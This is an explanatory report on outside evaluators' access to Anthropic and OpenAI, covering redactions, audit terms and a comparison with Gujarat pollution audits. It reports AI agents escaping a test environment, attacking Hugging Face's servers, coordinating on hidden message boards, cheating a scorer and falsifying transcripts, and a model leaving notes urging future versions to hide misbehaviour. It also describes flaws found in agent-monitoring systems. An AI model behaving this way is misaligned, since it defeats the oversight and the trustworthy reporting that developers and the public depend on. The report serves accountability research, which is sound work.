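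But the test scores came from Anthropic, and if the company had selected them to mislead METR, METR might not have noticed. This is less of a concern than usual because the result contradicted what Anthropic had told the public in August. However, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may well like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will let METR contradict it about how fast its models are improving, but weaker evidence of what would happen if METR found that the company's safeguards had failed.

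The correction also came late, as METR published its verdict on the models of July 15 nearly four months after that date. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the project, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. The missing parts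 include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to that policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

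McCandlish's argument is reasonable. If AI progress is dangerously fast, it would be strange to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which ones Anthropic would have made for safety alone. Anthropic could also have shown the full report to a second outside evaluator under the same duty of confidentiality, who would have checked METR's reasoning without revealing the redacted material to competitors.

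Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report, but METR could still publish its main findings. This did less damage than redacting conclusions would have, because it didn't make an unfavorable report look favorable. But the cuts made it much harder for anyone to check whether METR had made a mistake.

### Six evaluators inside the company

On September 12, while METR was still working through this data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One of his proposals was to bring outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to do this without waiting for others. OpenAI made a similar pledge.

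The companies were more guarded in the negotiations that followed. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the negotiations are difficult partly because assessing a risk can require the information a company most wants to protect. Another person said Anthropic had recently become more open in its talks.

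On October 15, Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a Reuters report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. The six can publish their assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

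Developers used to be able to insist on approving some of METR's reports. The four companies whose internal models METR examined in early 2026 had no such right over the resulting publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this as a meaningful improvement, but METR warned that it hadn't designed the project to provide robust accountability. Anthropic still had a full veto as late as its August engagement with Jurkovic and colleagues.

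The effect of the new terms depends largely on how narrow the redaction categories turn out to be. The announced ones are customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, which the evaluators aren't supposed to see anyway. Reuters introduced its list with "such as", so there may be others. On an ordinary reading, the announced categories wouldn't have let Anthropic remove most of what it took out of the November report. Figures on staff numbers or on how staff use AI, for instance, are not details of model architecture. But if Anthropic could treat anything that might help a competitor as architecture, the new terms would allow nearly as much redaction as the old ones. METR could then embarrass the company by objecting in public, but readers still wouldn't see the evidence.

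Nobody outside has yet seen how the terms work when the findings are unwelcome. METR's list of publications up to November 5 contains no report from the six under the October arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review under the older terms. McCandlish described the November investigation as separate from the embedded evaluators and said it had begun well before.

In a smaller project from March 2026, a METR employee working inside Anthropic spent three weeks attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had suggested the exercise. The attacks would probably have failed if the defences had been sound, so the result is much better evidence of their quality than the company's description of them would have been.

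### SecureBio and the three tiers

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing a system with three tiers, which CNA describes as follows.

| Tier | What the evaluator can examine | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined subject | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions that it can publicly dispute |
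| Third | Nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of the previous version of Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and is now reviewing the one in the August risk report. Some technical details in this field are too dangerous to publish, but Anthropic could redact those, as it does with METR. Requiring approval also lets Anthropic withhold a general conclusion, such as that it has underestimated the risk.

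Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the review is finished. Starting with tighter limits makes sense for an evaluator that has to handle dangerous information, but it means SecureBio is writing about Anthropic while Anthropic decides whether to loosen those limits. A critical review might not hurt SecureBio's chances, but the people writing it can't be sure of that. If SecureBio does publish serious criticism and is then given more access and freedom, other evaluators will have less reason to worry that criticism will count against them.

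The middle tier would solve most of this problem without embedding evaluators at Anthropic. An evaluator who sees only one chapter and the evidence for it can still tell readers when that evidence is weak, if it doesn't need permission to do so.

### The partnership with Accenture

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it was working on an arrangement for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate its models, try to break their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their partnership over five years.

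One of Anthropic's own criteria is that outside evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture could argue that it meets this criterion because it is a very large company with many other clients and would survive losing Anthropic.

But a company can have a large financial interest in another without depending on it. The planned investment averages at least $200 million a year from each side, well over twice the $71 million in commitments that METR raised from all its donors in six months. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, it would damage a venture in which its parent company had invested heavily. Faculty's staff could understand this even if Accenture's managers never told them to go easy on Anthropic.

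Dependence can also arise inside a large firm. Faculty may rely on Anthropic for much of its work even if Accenture as a whole doesn't, and the people who write the assessments work for Faculty. Accenture could reduce the problem by keeping the evaluators' pay and promotion separate from the partnership's results and by publishing how much of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic.

Faculty's work can still be useful. Its engineers may find faults that Anthropic wants to fix, and a business partner has its own reasons to want a product that works. But because of that partnership, a clean report from Faculty should persuade outsiders less than the same report from METR would, unless Faculty publishes enough of its methods for others to repeat the tests.

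### Bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, thinks the comparison works against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of established procedure. He says six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the news, calling it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

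The work behind METR's November report took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, and dealt mainly with how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up and why. Six people have about 300 person-weeks in a year, before holidays, which is enough for roughly ten or eleven investigations of that size. The misalignment chapter in Anthropic's August report rests on eight main claims. Checking each one as thoroughly could take the team most of a year, by which time Anthropic would have newer models.

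Krell is therefore right that the six evaluators can't cover everything, but they don't necessarily have to. Tax inspectors examine only a small share of returns, but people still have a reason to be honest because they don't know whether theirs will be chosen. The evaluators can have a similar effect if they choose what to examine and Anthropic can't predict their choice. Suppose they closely examine a fifth of the company's safety claims and detect 90% of the false ones among them. They would have only an 18% chance of catching any particular false claim, but if the company made ten, they would have about an 86% chance of catching at least one. A clean report would still be weak evidence about any single claim they hadn't examined, so METR would need to list what it left out.

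Of the differences between bank examiners and Anthropic's outside evaluators, staff numbers are the easiest to fix. A bank doesn't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may publish, and it can't turn them away if it dislikes their findings. Anthropic selected METR and agreed the terms with it, and experts told Reuters that this power to choose threatened the evaluators' independence.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of a risk report and could choose some of the reviewers. thezvi noted in his post on the August report that the trust had not requested one. The trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so a reviewer it appointed would be less independent than a bank examiner, but the managers who made the claims would not have picked the reviewer.

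## Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI has also let outsiders work in its offices, but on shorter and narrower assignments than Anthropic has given METR. The best-documented one was an investigation of an accident in the summer of 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The company then dismissed three of its own safety researchers, one of whom says it objected to how he had communicated with METR. In November, it announced four more assignments for outsiders.

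### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, would assess how the models had behaved and publish the terms of their work.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first invited them for two days. After they raised questions about gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

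The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, selected with a simple search for agents that had used a secret message board. The investigators then took 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

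Auditors can rarely test whether a company has given them everything. Here OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the records from the board, but if it had left an agent out of the transcripts, that agent's messages would still have been on the board.

Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a syndicated New York Times report. The team did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have got a less detailed and partly mistaken account.

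The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI first said, in July, that its agents had wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. Many had received impossible tasks by accident and already knew that no legitimate solution existed.

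Agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, though the ones the investigators noticed were small and obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, wrote that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They were trying to fool an automated scorer. But the false entries are still a concern for a company that monitors its agents by reading their transcripts, or for an auditor who relies on the same transcripts.

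OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covered the full two months of the incident, but in less depth. It contained essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models, according to the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. The METR report quotes the agents often enough for readers to form their own view of why they joined in. OpenAI limited it to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The investigators' private version has more than one hundred, and they paraphrased some of the others in the public report.

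### Questions the investigators could not ask

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for incidents of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It had, because an estimated 30–40% of the test's targets were impossible to break into by the permitted route, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was reasonable but also convenient for OpenAI, because the answer points to a flaw in the test rather than in the company's safeguards.

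The agreement excluded the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a broader pattern. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta's allegation concerns the kind of broader pattern that the investigators had no mandate to look for.

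OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from the final week. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told the New York Times that this later breach was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

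A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This is one of the most awkward facts about the company's conduct, and OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing it. The alert fell within the agreed dates, but the seven questions did not cover how staff had responded, so the investigators could not check whether there had been other missed warnings.

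OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope, so the statement is not an endorsement, though readers could easily take it as one.

The investigation therefore verified much more about the agents than about the company. The investigators had a good chance of noticing if OpenAI had misdescribed the agents' motives, and they published a different explanation from OpenAI's first one. But their report would have been much the same even if OpenAI's repairs were inadequate.

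### Investigating AI agents with AI agents

Three people worked for six days, or 18 person-days, about an eighth of the time METR later spent on the speed of Anthropic's research. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The investigators therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that METR had tested in June, for most of the reading.

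Sol made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and an unreleased research model made up nearly all the rest. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Sol's analysis was well over a thousand pages long and contained serious mistakes. It missed a large amount of data for one chart and made up differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk told the New York Times that the analysis was "very credulous". The investigators checked what they could by hand. They did not catch Sol lying, but said they might not have noticed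 if it had lied.

In a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader asked whether the investigators could have used Anthropic's Claude or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send its transcripts to a competitor, but an open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own machines and would have been less likely to share Sol's biases. Even a weaker model might have helped by flagging passages it interpreted differently from Sol.

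The investigators said they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. But OpenAI had set the time limit, and with several more weeks they could have read many more of the important passages themselves.

### Redactions and goodwill

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from their report. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where the text notes it. One such note marks missing context on how OpenAI had trained and used the research model.

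OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admitted in a footnote that worry about future investigations had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, since a report that hurt OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They stood by their substantive claims.

It was unusually candid of them to say so. The admission is also a reason to give more weight to the report's facts than to its tone, including its praise for OpenAI's openness.

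METR and Redwood had worse terms in a separate exercise that summer. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from each organisation looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

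The summary is good evidence that the monitoring system had flaws, but much weaker evidence of how bad they were, because a reader can't tell whether OpenAI removed something worse.

### The dismissal of three researchers

On October 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three employees, whom press reports named as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

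The three then published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak wrote separately that he had heard he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' behaviour open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

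OpenAI denied this on October 9. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It added that it remained very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It did not say what the three had shared or with whom.

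Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because an employee can breach confidentiality while helping an evaluator, and a company can also enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against people who embarrass it. Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals can make later audits less informative. The remaining staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so their safest response is to tell evaluators as little as possible.

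The Hugging Face investigation shows what an auditor could lose without access to a company's staff. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, well before the period under investigation. Another said that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another so readily. Both remarks pointed to causes and patterns that would not have been obvious from the transcripts alone, though the investigators had no mandate to pursue them.

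Suppose ten employees know about a problem that appears in no document, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an auditor. The auditor then has an 89% chance of hearing about it from at least one of them. If worry about their jobs reduces each employee's chance to 5%, the auditor's chance falls to 40%. An auditor who hears nothing would then have learned very little, because silence would be the likely result even if the problem existed. (These figures treat the employees' decisions as independent. Frightened colleagues are more likely to go quiet together, which would make the auditor's chances worse still.)

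OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators. A list of employees allowed to talk could help if it reassured the people on it, but it could also keep evaluators away from everyone else.

### The four pilots

OpenAI announced on November 16 that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the analysis of what happens inside a model. The descriptions below come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by ITPro and in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

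| Evaluator | Subject | Material it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training data and records, monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, training and test records, monitoring records |
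| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models' internal workings |

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and in the usual classification of audits it would be closer to a first-party review than a third-party one. The work may still make the models safer. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but Goodfire may still find it hard to assess a possible buyer impartially.

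METR's pilot covers a single reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI chose the run, and METR can decide what to look for within it. OpenAI acknowledges this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed. The largest run is a sensible place to start, since the newest and most capable models may come from it. But finding no problems there would be little evidence about the company's other runs. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

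Apollo's pilot is the closest to an audit because it starts from four claims about subversion, meaning models' covert resistance to their developers' control. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are far from trivial, because OpenAI had itself reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

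Six Apollo employees have four months for this. They can examine training runs, including the models' reasoning and rewards, and can query versions of a model from different stages of training. This should let them see whether training rewarded bad behaviour, which a test of the finished model could give only indirect evidence of. They will find it harder to confirm that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, because they can examine only the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI can also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

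Transluce has six weeks for its pilot assessment at OpenAI, starting in early December. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR takes no payment either.

Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs to be able to keep out anyone who might pass secrets to a competitor. But conflict of interest is a looser ground, and OpenAI might be tempted to use it to exclude a former employee or a public critic. Transluce could reduce this risk by reporting how many of its candidates OpenAI rejected and why.

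### Whom the evaluators can talk to

Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. Its evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried an NPR report. An employee therefore can't use Apollo to report a problem quietly. Given October's dismissals, the people with the most troubling information may be the least willing to ask OpenAI for permission.

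Apollo can publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule is reasonable in some respects, since employees can misremember things or speak about work they don't know well, and an official statement makes the company answerable for what it says. But an attestation doesn't verify anything by itself, any more than OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did. The rule also lets OpenAI block what an employee has said. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test because a launch was close, and no document records this, OpenAI can prevent publication by declining to attest to it.

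Apollo's right to report refusals gives OpenAI less reason to refuse only the damaging statements. If OpenAI attested to every harmless statement and refused only the damaging ones, readers would soon treat each refusal as bad news. But OpenAI could also refuse some harmless statements, citing confidentiality, which would make every refusal harder to interpret. How much the public learns depends largely on whether Apollo can name the subject of a refused statement. "OpenAI would not confirm what we heard about skipped tests" would be far more informative than "OpenAI declined two attestations".

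### Redactions and unreleased models

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. A damaging finding often rests on confidential material, so OpenAI may have legitimate grounds for removing the details that would make the finding convincing.

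Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. It sits above the company's managers and could act on the findings, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

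Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The model behind about 95% of the Hugging Face attack was one of these internal models. Under the same terms, Transluce could tell the committee that such a model was dangerous but could not say so publicly. Even a wholly favourable report would therefore give the public almost no evidence about the internal models.

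### The right to describe the restrictions

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers its right to publicly explain its conditions and limits essential to the agreement. Transluce has a similar right. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce says it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can also disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected those conclusions.

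This right can make a report much more informative even if it doesn't restore any of the missing evidence. Suppose an auditor examines 100 false claims and detects 70 of them, and the company then uses redactions to make 50 of those 70 reports look clean. Readers would see 80 clean reports on false claims: the 50 redacted ones and the 30 that the auditor missed. If the auditor can attach a warning to each of the 50, only 30 clean reports appear without one, and the false-pass rate for reports without a warning is 30% rather than 80%.

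The benefit depends on auditors being willing to give the warning, and METR's footnote about future investigations suggests that they may hesitate in borderline cases. The right would be more reliable if the agreement required evaluators to list every refusal and redaction by category, because completing a list required every time would not make them look hostile.

### Altman's pledge

Altman pledged employee-like access on September 12, after Anthropic had announced its own plans. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

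Employees reading Slack can come across problems they didn't know to ask about, such as a complaint about a broken monitor or an argument over whether to delay a release. An evaluator who lacks these messages and has to request each set of records must already suspect what might be in them.

thezvi makes a further criticism, which is that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Employee-like access would be especially useful for that, because the evidence is likely to be in messages, approvals and recollections as well as in test results. He welcomes the pilots and calls all four evaluators good choices, but he doesn't think they fulfil the pledge. All three dismissed researchers also see them as a retreat from it. Balesni recalls hearing outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements to their access in the week he left OpenAI,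 and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised so much more.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. In its announcement, OpenAI also described the pilots as supporting its commitments under a voluntary accord it signed at the White House in September. According to thezvi, the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

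The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a trial. Evaluators and developers still have to work out problems such as how to protect customers' data, and a short project is an easy way to find mistakes. But the lack of standards does little to justify stopping so far short of the promise. In October, Anthropic gave METR's staff roughly the access that its own risk researchers have, even though no agreed standard existed then either.

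OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, which will give OpenAI a chance to show that it meant what it said about deeper access. The assessment is meant to cover more models and include information on how test results affect release decisions, but they have not settled the details. If Transluce can then publish what it finds about internal models and talk to staff without prior approval, the present limits will look like those of a cautious first attempt.

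## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

AI developers have worked with outside evaluators for only a few years, and on varying terms, so it is hard to tell how much the terms affect the findings. Economists tested this directly for pollution audits in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India. They changed the audit terms for about half of a group of polluting factories, kept the existing terms for the rest, and had other engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

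### How plants bought their audits

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump effluent into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants (Pande and Datla, *Fighting Pollution with Data*, 2016). The Gujarat High Court therefore ordered the plants with the most potential to pollute to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant in the class that the experiment later covered chose and paid its own private audit firm.

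Auditors visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its air and water emissions, and reported to the plant and the board. Every audit team needed four qualified members and could audit at most 15 plants a year. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, but hardly anyone checked the readings.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, or roughly $480 at the time. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. Rakesh Shah, a veteran auditor, told Pande and Datla that plants' incentive to report their actual pollution was "frankly zero". Some plants did want a careful audit, since his own firm refused to bid against others and charged at least 80,000 rupees. In 2005 a group of manufacturers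 sued to end the scheme, complaining that the board did nothing with the reports. They lost in 2010.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new terms for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the ordinary system.

Under the new terms, a plant had to use an auditor the researchers chose at random. It couldn't look for a lenient one or dismiss one who reported high pollution. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund that the researchers had raised for the study. This was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

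Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots with the same methods. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not which plants would get one. In the first year, the researchers set no penalty for doing badly on the back-checks.

In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. They scored auditors by how far their readings differed from the back-checks, and paid 35,000 rupees per audit to the least accurate quarter, 40,000 to the next quarter and 52,500 to the more accurate half. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

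The researchers also used the back-checks to measure true pollution. Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges made unannounced back-checks at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, whose auditors had not been warned that this could happen. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the engineers found under both sets of terms.

### Readings just below the limit

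The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks.

Suppose ten chimneys have true readings of 40, 90, 120, 140, 170, 200, 260, 340, 500 and 900, and the limit is 150. Two readings are in the band just below the limit, from 112.5 to 150, and six are above it. An auditor who wants to keep the client changes the six illegal readings to figures such as 135 or 145, so eight of the ten are now in the band and all ten appear to comply. An auditor who never takes a sample might write 140 for every chimney, including the one that emits 40. A figure just under the limit keeps the plant out of trouble and is less conspicuous than a very low one.

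Audit readings bunched in a narrow band below the legal limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have bunched there if plants were saving money by cleaning their smoke only enough to stay legal. Plants also knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day. This may account for some of the gap between audits and back-checks, but it doesn't explain why so many audit readings landed in the same narrow band. Plants under the new terms also knew their audit dates, yet their auditors reported far more violations.

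Auditors in the ordinary system reported 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, while the back-checks put 59% over it. Even if every plant the auditors flagged was a real violator, they passed at least 88% of violators (52 of every 59). A clean reading was then at most about 1.13 times as likely for a plant within the limit as for a violator. These audits therefore gave reassurance but almost no verification, since a clean reading could raise the probability that a plant was within the limit from 41% to at most 44%.

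### Results under the new terms

Across all the pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new terms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The published figures imply that the false-pass rate, the share of illegal readings reported as legal, was at least 65% for ordinary auditors and at least about 14% under the new terms. These are minimums because an auditor who wrongly passes one plant and wrongly flags another leaves the totals unchanged. Some false reporting continued under the new terms. For particulates, 39% of those auditors' readings were in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

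A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new terms. For one of the pollutants, biochemical oxygen demand (a measure of organic waste in water), that is about 43 milligrams per litre among plants whose effluent received no further treatment. The average at those plants was 191, and the legal limit was 30. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the fieldwork, gives the overall cut as 28%, but the paper reports it only in standard deviations.

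Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Plants slightly over the limit probably had little reason to change even when reports became more accurate, because they rarely faced severe penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

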